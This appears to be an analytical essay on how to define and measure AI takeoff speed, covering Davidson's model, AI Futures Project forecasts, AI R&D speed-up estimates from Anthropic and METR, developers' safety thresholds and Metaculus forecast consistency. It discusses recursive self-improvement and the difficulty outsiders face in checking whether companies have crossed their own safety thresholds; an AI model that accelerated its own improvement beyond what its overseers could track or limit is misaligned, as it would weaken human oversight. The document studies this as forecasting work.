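| Percentile | Simulation, tasks in the whole economy | Simulation, tasks in AI research | Davidson's own view, whole economy | Davidson's own view, AI research |
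|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years | 25 years |

Takeoff is longer when measured on research tasks because AI probably reaches 20 per cent of them sooner. Davidson predicts a three-year takeoff by his own definition. He also expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, which would be the length of takeoff by a definition that starts at human level, as Bostrom's does.

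### What reviewers disputed

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique addressed to Davidson, focuses on the size of the gap. Some of Davidson's evidence comes from how ability rises with training compute within one field, such as Go. The reviewer objects that the gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid work is for AI than the easiest, and that those are usually in different fields. Comparisons of human and animal brains suggest a gap of about two orders of magnitude, and comparisons of AI models suggest about five. Davidson chose a value between them. The reviewer regards such figures mostly as lower bounds, in which case Davidson should use the larger one. A gap of five orders of magnitude would take ten years to cross at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, without any help from automation.

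Another objection, if correct, implies faster progress. Davidson treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on computing power, but the reviewer cites evidence that the multiplier grows with the size of the training run. Researchers found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design widened with scale. If this held all the way from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, Davidson's method would underestimate the benefit of that one change by a factor of about 150.

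The reviewer expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster than the model predicts, because a new trick, perhaps in how models reason step by step, might "push us rapidly over the finish line". The reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than predicted if no such trick appeared. Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* gives five arguments for later median dates.

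The reviewer also wanted tests of the model, such as starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following decade. A partial test is now available. In the forum discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Davidson's model and the earlier one by Ajeya Cotra that it extends. Alexander found that both models were close on spending and computation per dollar, but put algorithmic improvement at 30 per cent a year when the actual figure was 200 per cent. If that difference of nearly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year lasted throughout the takeoff, Davidson's calculation would give a little under five years instead of eight, with no change in his estimate of the gap.

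### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, measures time from the automated coder, a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's end point is lower, requiring only the standard of a human professional. The project's last milestone is superintelligence.

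In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The new evidence, mostly about programming, led them to expect takeoff to begin earlier but hardly changed the time they expected between these two milestones. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

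The median interval between two milestones can differ from the gap between their median dates, so readers can't calculate it by subtracting one date from the other. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. In the first, the automated coder arrives in 2028 and AI that outperforms the top experts follows in 2029. In the second, the dates are 2030 and 2036, and in the third they are 2034 and 2035. The median dates are 2030 and 2035, five years apart, but the intervals are one, six and one years, so the median interval is one year.

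The AI Futures Project updated its model again in August 2026 to allow for the time it takes to train a new AI model before a better algorithm has any effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland's main reason is that it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. A third author, Brendan Halstead, added limits to the time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case real research has delays that the model misses. He also sets a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not show that they were wrong.

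### Grading reality against AI 2027

In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the early part of the scenario with actual events and concludes that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent.

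A pace of 50 per cent means that reality takes twice as long as the scenario to reach the same point. To project a milestone, the group stretches the time since the scenario began:

projected date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. Applying the formula to both ends of the takeoff gives these results:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
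|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | start of 2027 | start of 2028 | 1 year |
| 75% | mid-2027 | late 2028 | 1.3 years |
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 | 1.5 years |

In February the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which lengthened the takeoff to two years and moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The single percentage combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the best score in the scenario rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's time horizon, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew at 104 per cent of the pace of one central trajectory from the forecasting group's 2025 model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace of the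 trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error.

The estimate of about 65 per cent also depends on averaging over categories of prediction. When the group averaged individual predictions instead, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. The group trusts the second method less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In August it also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the rise from 65 to 75 per cent may come from a change in what it graded.

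The pace can also rise without any acceleration if the scenario's starting value was too high, because progress then looks slow at first and seems to speed up later. Suppose a scenario has a quantity growing from 10 to 20 in the first year and to 30 in the second, but it actually starts at 5 and grows to 15 and then 25. After one year it is where the scenario had it at six months, so the pace is 50 per cent. After two years it is where the scenario had it at 18 months, so the pace is 75 per cent.

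Similarly, the group now thinks its estimate for early 2025 of how much AI speeds up AI research was too high. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. The group acknowledges that "pace" is a less natural description for this measure.

A pace below 100 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters overestimated the speed of progress, because the scenario was not everyone's central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, was 2030.

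The grades so far cover only the period leading up to takeoff. Multiplying the length of takeoff by the same factor assumes that whatever slowed this earlier period will slow takeoff proportionally. In both Davidson's model and the AI Futures Project's, the length of takeoff depends heavily on how much AI accelerates research once it does most of the research itself. Even a 2025 revenue figure that matches the scenario exactly is weak evidence about that acceleration.

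### Counting useful work instead of days

*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a short essay that came out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps Bostrom's two milestones but proposes a different clock. It measures how much work towards making AI safe people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. In symbols, if *e*(*t*) is the rate of useful safety work relative to today's, the length of the takeoff is

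*W* = ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t*, taken from the first milestone to the second

A two-year takeoff allows two years of work at today's rate. If new tools made every researcher 100 times as effective, a ten-day takeoff would allow the equivalent of 1,000 days of work at today's rate, or 2.7 years. In the essay's more extreme case, human-level AI is made by simulating people who keep their concern for humanity. They could think much faster than people do now, so a takeoff of a few days might stay fully under control.

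This measure comes close to capturing why people care about duration. Baumann's economic and political time also replace calendar time, but they count changes in the world whether or not anyone can use them to make AI safer. However, *e*(*t*) is hard to measure. The essay suggests counting AI safety papers or adding up the part of GDP that comes from people, but only as illustrations. Counting papers would be especially misleading if AI could write thousands that nobody had time to check.

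One reply argues that people's capacity for work changes too much to serve as a unit, since crises such as the Second World War have raised output far beyond what anyone thought possible. It also points out that nobody knows how much work the problem requires. This second objection is a bigger problem for policy than for measurement, because someone could still establish that one takeoff allowed twice as much safety work as another without knowing whether either amount was enough.

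### Can an outsider date the milestones?

Measuring the length of a takeoff requires dating its start and end. Davidson accepts that his quantities are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". In 2023 he estimated that AI had automated less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks. He reasoned that automating 1 per cent would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, and AI sales were far smaller. By the same reasoning, the revenue reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 still corresponds to well under 1 per cent.

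Davidson's starting point, however, depends on what firms *could* hand over to AI within a year if they tried, while revenue reflects only what they have already handed over. In 2026, an enthusiast could claim that AI had already passed 20 per cent and that firms were slow to adopt it, and a sceptic could reply that AI was far below that level because most attempts to hand over work would fail. They could settle the disagreement only if a large part of the economy tried.

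The automated coder raises the same problem within a single company. Its definition refers to a choice between AI and human engineers that no company has to make, and outsiders would not see the company's evidence about which it would choose. The group therefore estimates the date from how much AI speeds up programming. Estimates of the present speed-up range from 1.04 times, in a METR study that probably understates it, to an average of 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months and that the automated coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20 times. On those assumptions, the milestone would arrive in autumn 2027 under the higher estimate and in spring 2030 under the lower one.

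One reader of the August update objected that even an enormous speed-up doesn't show that AI could work without programmers, since it may make programmers more productive without replacing them. Another asked how a company without coders would find managers who understood code, and suggested that AI Futures Project could track how much programming experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software. This would date a related milestone, but one that outsiders could observe.

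Broad milestones lead to disputes even after a deadline has passed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as "mostly false", and adds that uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin defined human-level AI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, and offered to bet up to $100,000 that it would exist by the end of 2025. The same review grades his prediction as false. His definition was easier to grade because it named one skill and one person, but that also makes it a poor guide to AI as a whole.

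Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 so that events could prove it false. It then gave the prediction a probability of about 6 per cent, though Anthropic could still say that it meant something else.

Partial successes don't make the later milestones easier to date. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. The comparison covers only tasks with verifiable answers. If AI surpasses experts at one kind of task after another, people may disagree for years about when it surpassed them at "virtually all" tasks.

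Small errors in dating the milestones matter because the forecast intervals are short. Suppose a takeoff lasts 18 months and observers can date each milestone only to within six months either way. They could then record a duration anywhere from six months to two and a half years, which includes both Kokotajlo's median of one year and Lifland's of two.

### How the choice of start changes the length

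Two careful observers with perfect information could also disagree because they chose different starting points. The table uses the simplified version of Davidson's model to show by how much. It gives the time until AI can automate every task, first at a constant speed and then with the feedback from automation.

| Share of tasks automated at the start | Constant speed | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
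| 5% | 9.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 20% | 8 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2 years | 10 weeks |

All four rows describe the same takeoff. With feedback, moving the start from 20 to 50 per cent cuts the measured length by three fifths, because progress is slowest at the beginning. Moving the end from 100 to 90 per cent would shorten it by less than three weeks. The second result depends on tasks becoming automatable at a steady rate as effective compute grows. If the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, the choice of end point could matter more than the choice of start.

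Forecasters can avoid some of this by reporting several intervals from the same model. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page of Davidson's online model lists five. They include intervals for the automation of the whole economy and of AI research, the time AI takes to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten, and the time growth in world output takes to rise from 5 to 20 per cent a year.

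The growth interval is the only one of the five that an outsider could date from published national accounts. Growth last exceeded 5 per cent in 2006, and Davidson would exclude any year in which growth was only a recovery from a war or disaster. But dating takeoff this way has the same problems as measuring AI through GDP.

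## The speed of AI research as the criterion

Davidson's model and the AI Futures Project's both produce short takeoffs mainly because AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano treated this feedback as something forecasters could look for directly. He predicted that at some point an AI system would make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling of research speed might then take only six months, and the one after that three months.

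Christiano's criterion was how fast the whole field produces results, after all the delays that occur in practice. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if an AI laid out a better chip and people could then write a research paper in one month instead of two. Christiano answered that AI would have to make the entire field move twice as fast.

### The vertical axis and the gatekeeper

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. He had a rough feeling that progress had been faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but he couldn't say what had been faster. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires, which falls as methods improve. Another option was to hold spending fixed and track the quality of the results. Yudkowsky thought the fall in required computing power would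 be interesting to measure, but he wasn't sure that it mattered.

The axis also determines what "twice as fast" means. Suppose the computing power that a task requires falls threefold a year at first and ninefold a year later. Measured in orders of magnitude, progress has become twice as fast, because a ninefold fall equals two successive threefold falls. Someone who plotted tasks per unit of computing power would see a yearly gain of 800 per cent instead of 200, and might call progress four times as fast.

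Yudkowsky's other objection was that people could slow research down. If AI sped up every part of research except journal editors' approval of papers, the field might never move twice as fast, however capable AI became. Christiano accepted that his prediction would then be wrong. But he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people could not or would not use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later began to. Anyone waiting for research speed to double first would then get little warning, because research would stay at its old speed until they began using AI.

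### Share of the work and speed of the whole

The research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of AI progress:

research speed-up = pace with AI / pace of the same people and computers without AI

The speed-up from AI is different from the share of research work that AI does. If AI takes over a task and needs as long as a person did, its share rises but the pace stays the same. The speed-up also differs from acceleration, which compares the pace now with the pace in an earlier period. A company that doubles its pace by hiring more people has accelerated without any help from AI. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could double the speed of research while the pace of progress stays level.

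Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a project needs 100 days and AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five times.

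| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 2 times faster | AI is 10 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice they would do more of the tasks that AI had made faster, such as small experiments, so the true speed-up could be somewhat higher.

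Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint once Claude was producing most of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in a later Anthropic study, AI agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same sessions could finish in a fifth of the time, but people would no longer be answering the agents' questions or approving their work. Directing and supervising AI also grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

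Counts of output can therefore rise much faster than the speed of research. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that Anthropic's engineers were each submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, and cites the study's warning that more code is not necessarily better.

### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written research speed into their safety policies. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 set a threshold at "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". AI would have crossed it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. By 2026 Anthropic was asking whether AI had caused a sustained twofold acceleration. The cause matters because effective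 compute also grows when companies spend more on computers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. An internal safety group advises on whether a model has reached a level, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

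| Threshold | Required effect | Baseline | Window | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021 | AI progress twice as fast | people without AI | none given | none given |
| Anthropic, 2025 | two years of growth in effective compute within one | average from early 2018 to early 2024 | one year | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2026 | twofold acceleration caused by AI | earlier pace of progress | "sustained" | Anthropic |
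| OpenAI, High | a skilled assistant for every researcher | the same researchers in 2024 | none given | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical | a new generation five times as fast | pace in 2024 | several months | OpenAI |

By Amdahl's law, AI must help with at least half of the work to double the speed of research, and with at least four fifths to make it five times as fast. If people still did a quarter of the research at their old pace, the speed-up would be at most fourfold even if AI did everything else instantly, which falls short of OpenAI's fivefold condition. The "High" level is harder to translate into a speed because a good assistant may save one researcher most of the week and another almost nothing.

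The baseline can matter as much as the factor. Anthropic's recent pace, about 29 index points a year, is roughly twice its own earlier rate but three and a half times the rate at which the record on Epoch AI's similar index rose before April 2024. The second comparison is loose because the two indices differ, and it includes an acceleration that Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

### An index of who leads the work

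In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

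Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls the index behind these figures a prototype and says the company built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

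These figures are compatible with very different speeds. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time, and Claude does the work it leads ten times as fast. If nothing else changes, research goes 1.3 times as fast. If the roughly 64 per cent of work at the "collaborates" level also goes twice as fast, research goes 2.2 times as fast. The index would be the same in both cases, because it records who directs the work, not how long it takes.

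The steep rise since February may also exaggerate the change. A task can move from AL3 to AL4, and so add to the 26 per cent, because Claude needs slightly less direction, even if the task takes about as long as before. Anthropic concluded in September that it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI.

Evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little improvement. That counts against the idea that its models are rapidly getting better at doing research on their own, but it is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, which depends mostly on how much the models help people.

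### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's investigation at Anthropic, published in November, went further than the index by trying to estimate the change in pace and how much of it AI had caused. According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

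That puts AI's contribution slightly below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 if the causes add, or 1.7 if they multiply. If they add, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the pace. The range puts AI's part anywhere between about 1.2 and 2.6, so the threshold is well inside it.

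The word "sustained" makes it even harder to judge whether the criterion has been met, because AI's present contribution may be only a few months old. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role than AI in late 2025.

People who have seen the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that AI seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

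Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain can differ from the company's. The figures could still be consistent with METR's own estimate. If AI made slightly more than half of the company's work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the company's work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast.

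Progress could also have sped up because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or used unusually large amounts of computing power. After the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be training that had given models general skills at long tasks. He doubted that AI was making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the jump.

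METR's later data make computing power a less likely explanation, because its researchers were confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Hiring is another possible cause, since NDTV reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year. But the company was also hiring during the baseline period, and staff growth can explain an acceleration only if it sped up or the new people contributed more. METR's 80 per cent is a judgement about how much each cause contributed, and a somewhat different judgement would move AI's share above or below the threshold.

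The result surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Would the feedback sustain itself?

A twofold speed-up does not show whether the next doubling will take more or less time than the last. Faster research shortens the time until the next doubling, but the easiest improvements may already be gone, which would lengthen it. If each doubling of research speed requires *h* times as much research as the one before, the next doubling takes *h*/2 times as long as the last, because research is now going twice as fast.

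| *h* | Months for successive doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | all doublings fit into 12 months |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | all doublings fit into 24 months |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | speed keeps doubling every six months |
| 3 | 6, 9, 13.5, 20 | each doubling takes longer than the last |

The first row is Christiano's sequence of six months and then three. It assumes that each doubling requires no more research than the one before, which is optimistic about how quickly ideas run out. In the first two rows, research speed would become infinite at a finite date, so something must limit it before then. One limit is Amdahl's law. If AI can never speed up a fifth of the work, research can go from twice to four times its original speed, but it can't double again.

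Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves completely differently with a multiplication factor of 1.001 than with one of 0.999. The table has a similar boundary at *h* = 2, but near it the difference builds up slowly. The first four doublings take about 22 months with *h* at 1.9 and about 26 months with *h* at 2.1. A reactor goes through thousands of generations of neutrons in a short time, whereas AI research might go through only two doublings in a year, so an observer could need several years of data to tell a self-sustaining loop from one that is fading.

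METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require *h* to stay low and AI to take over the work that people still do. According to Infobae, staff told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

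### Can anyone outside check?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Outsiders can see when a model was released, but not how many researchers or failed experiments went into it, or how long the finished model sat unused.

Nobody inside Anthropic can observe how fast its research would go without AI either, because the company has no second research department working without it. The best substitute is an experiment that allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others, but such experiments are becoming harder to run. In a February update on its trial with open-source developers, METR (2026) reported that more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers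 said they held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

If developers keep the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial, the result is biased downwards. Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of the work 1.2 times as fast and the other 40 per cent three times as fast. The true overall speed-up is about 1.6 times, but if developers keep all of the second kind out of the trial, the researchers will measure 1.2.

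Asking people is easier but has its own problems. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) distinguishes how fast people work from the value of what they produce. An engineer might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, and that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make. She does that task ten times as fast, but her contribution to the next model may hardly change.

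In a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR objected more basically that the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before then. It still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release.

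Giving outside researchers access to internal data helps, but the public then has to trust their judgement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promises a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

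Anthropic will thus use its own data to judge whether its models have crossed a threshold that it wrote. Its incentives conflict. During METR's investigation, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. A lower estimate of progress, however, would make it easier to argue that its models had not crossed a safety threshold.

A company could produce better evidence by assigning research projects at random to teams with its newest model and teams with the previous one. Staff might resent this less than losing AI entirely, and the comparison would measure what the new model added. It would not measure the full speed-up over working without AI, and it could miss benefits that spread between teams, for example if a team used the new model to write faster training software and a team with the previous model adopted that software. Evaluators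 who work inside the company could check the assignment and report the result without revealing how the teams achieved their gains.

Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with such evaluators. He also proposes laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A regulator enforcing such a limit would face the same choices of baseline and comparison. If the limit were 1.5 times the earlier pace of progress, Anthropic would have exceeded it under METR's estimate of 1.9, which is based on the company's own models, but not under the estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models.

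## Forecast questions about takeoff on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can give probabilities for future events and earn a reputation for accuracy. In March 2018, about a month after Christiano proposed the output-doubling criterion, his wording became Metaculus question 736, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018). The question closes to new forecasts in 2030, and Metaculus is due to declare the answer in 2050. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* cites the question as a common definition of slow takeoff.

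Three later questions are closely related. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (number 5406; WilliamKiely, 2020) leaves out the comparison with a one-year doubling. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling does?* (number 10574; Metaculus, 2022) covers Christiano's companion condition. For *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (number 7018; Metaculus, 2021), forecasters estimate the time from the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, to the first year in which world output is 25 per cent higher than in any previous year. The number is negative if the growth comes first.

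| Question | Closes | Resolves | Forecasters | Median, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 736: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | 2030 | 2050 | 222 | 57% |
| 10574: eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | end of 2029 | end of 2049 | 45 | 61% |
| 5406: any four-year doubling before 2050 | 2030 | 2050 | 92 | 43% |
| 7018: years from AGI to 25% growth | 2050 | 2200 | 65 | 3.4 years |

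The first three questions close about twenty years before they resolve, so the forecasts can't reflect anything people learn in 2035. Interest is already low. Question 736 stood at 57 per cent in both February and October 2025, with one additional forecaster by October. The figure more likely stayed the same because few people had revisited the question than because eight months of AI news had changed nobody's mind.

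### If output doubles in neither interval

The values for questions 736 and 5406 look contradictory. A slow takeoff by 2050 requires a four-year doubling by 2050, so it can't be more likely than such a doubling. Yet on the same day in October 2025, Metaculus had the slow takeoff at 57 per cent and the doubling at 43 per cent.

Whether this is a real contradiction depends on how question 736 resolves if output has not doubled over either a four-year or a one-year period by 2050. It could resolve "no", because no slow takeoff has occurred, or Metaculus could annul it, and the question's title fits either rule. Metaculus does not score annulled questions, so if it would annul this one, forecasters should ignore futures in which output doubles in neither way. The 57 per cent would then be the chance of a slow takeoff given that output doubles in one of the two ways.

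The second reading makes the two forecasts compatible. Let *S* be the probability of a slow takeoff by 2050, *F* the probability of a fast one, and *N* the probability of neither. Since a one-year doubling normally implies a four-year one, question 5406 covers both kinds of takeoff:

*S* + *F* = 0.43

*S* / (*S* + *F*) = 0.57

These give *S* = 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 25 per cent, *F* = 0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 18 per cent and *N* = 57 per cent. *N* equals the value of question 736 only by coincidence. On this reading, forecasters think it more likely than not that there will be no takeoff of either kind before 2050. If there is one, they put the chance that it is fast at 43 per cent, which is close to the 40 to 50 per cent in Christiano's later reply, although he also allowed for other outcomes.

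The deadline could also explain the gap between the forecasts, since only question 5406 has "before 2050" in its title, while question 736 has no date there. Someone could consistently give 57 per cent to a slow takeoff at any time and 43 per cent to a four-year doubling before 2050, provided that they assign at least 14 of those 57 percentage points to slow takeoffs that come later.

The estimate of 25, 18 and 57 per cent is fragile. Different people answered the two questions, on different dates, and they may have had different measures of output in mind. In December 2024, the median forecast for question 5406 was only 34 per cent, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 5 to 50 per cent. Ten months later the median was nine points higher with just one more forecaster, so most of the rise probably came from a few people changing their minds. The same calculation with the earlier median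 gives 20 per cent slow, 15 per cent fast and 66 per cent neither.

### The same growth at different prices

A second check compares several questions about a single event, the first year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak. On Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), the median was 2055 and the lower quartile was December 2035, so forecasters gave the event about a 25 per cent chance by the end of 2035. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will not exceed 130%*, a question about an economist's wager, forecasters gave an 85 per cent chance that no such year would occur before 2043, leaving 15 per cent for the event. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the event can't be less likely to happen by 2043 than by 2035.

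Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has questions about the same event with several deadlines. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?* stood at 45 per cent, and the version that ends in 2035 stood at 25 per cent. Both agree well with the Metaculus question about dates, so the 15 per cent, which came from 37 forecasters, is the outlier. The values are from different dates, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. With forecasts this far apart, someone citing a "crowd forecast" of explosive growth could pick the one that supports their argument.

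Questions about growth after AGI fit together better. The middle half of the forecasts for question 7018 runs from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it. This puts more than a quarter of the probability on 25 per cent growth arriving before AGI, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about useful weaker systems. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (2020), 174 forecasters gave a 58 per cent chance of a year with at least 30 per cent growth within fifteen years of human-level AI.

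By contrast, in October 2026, 35 forecasters on Metaculus put "average annual GDP growth" five years after AGI at only 7.4 per cent. If the average covers all five years, this is compatible with one year of explosive growth, because one year at 25 per cent and four at 3 per cent average 7.1 per cent. If it means growth in the fifth year, the forecasters expect a short boom or none.

### Two median dates and a gap

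The best-known Metaculus questions on AI are about dates. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) has about 1,800 forecasters, and a companion question on the first "general AI system" has about 1,900. The gap between the two median dates could be mistaken for the length of takeoff.

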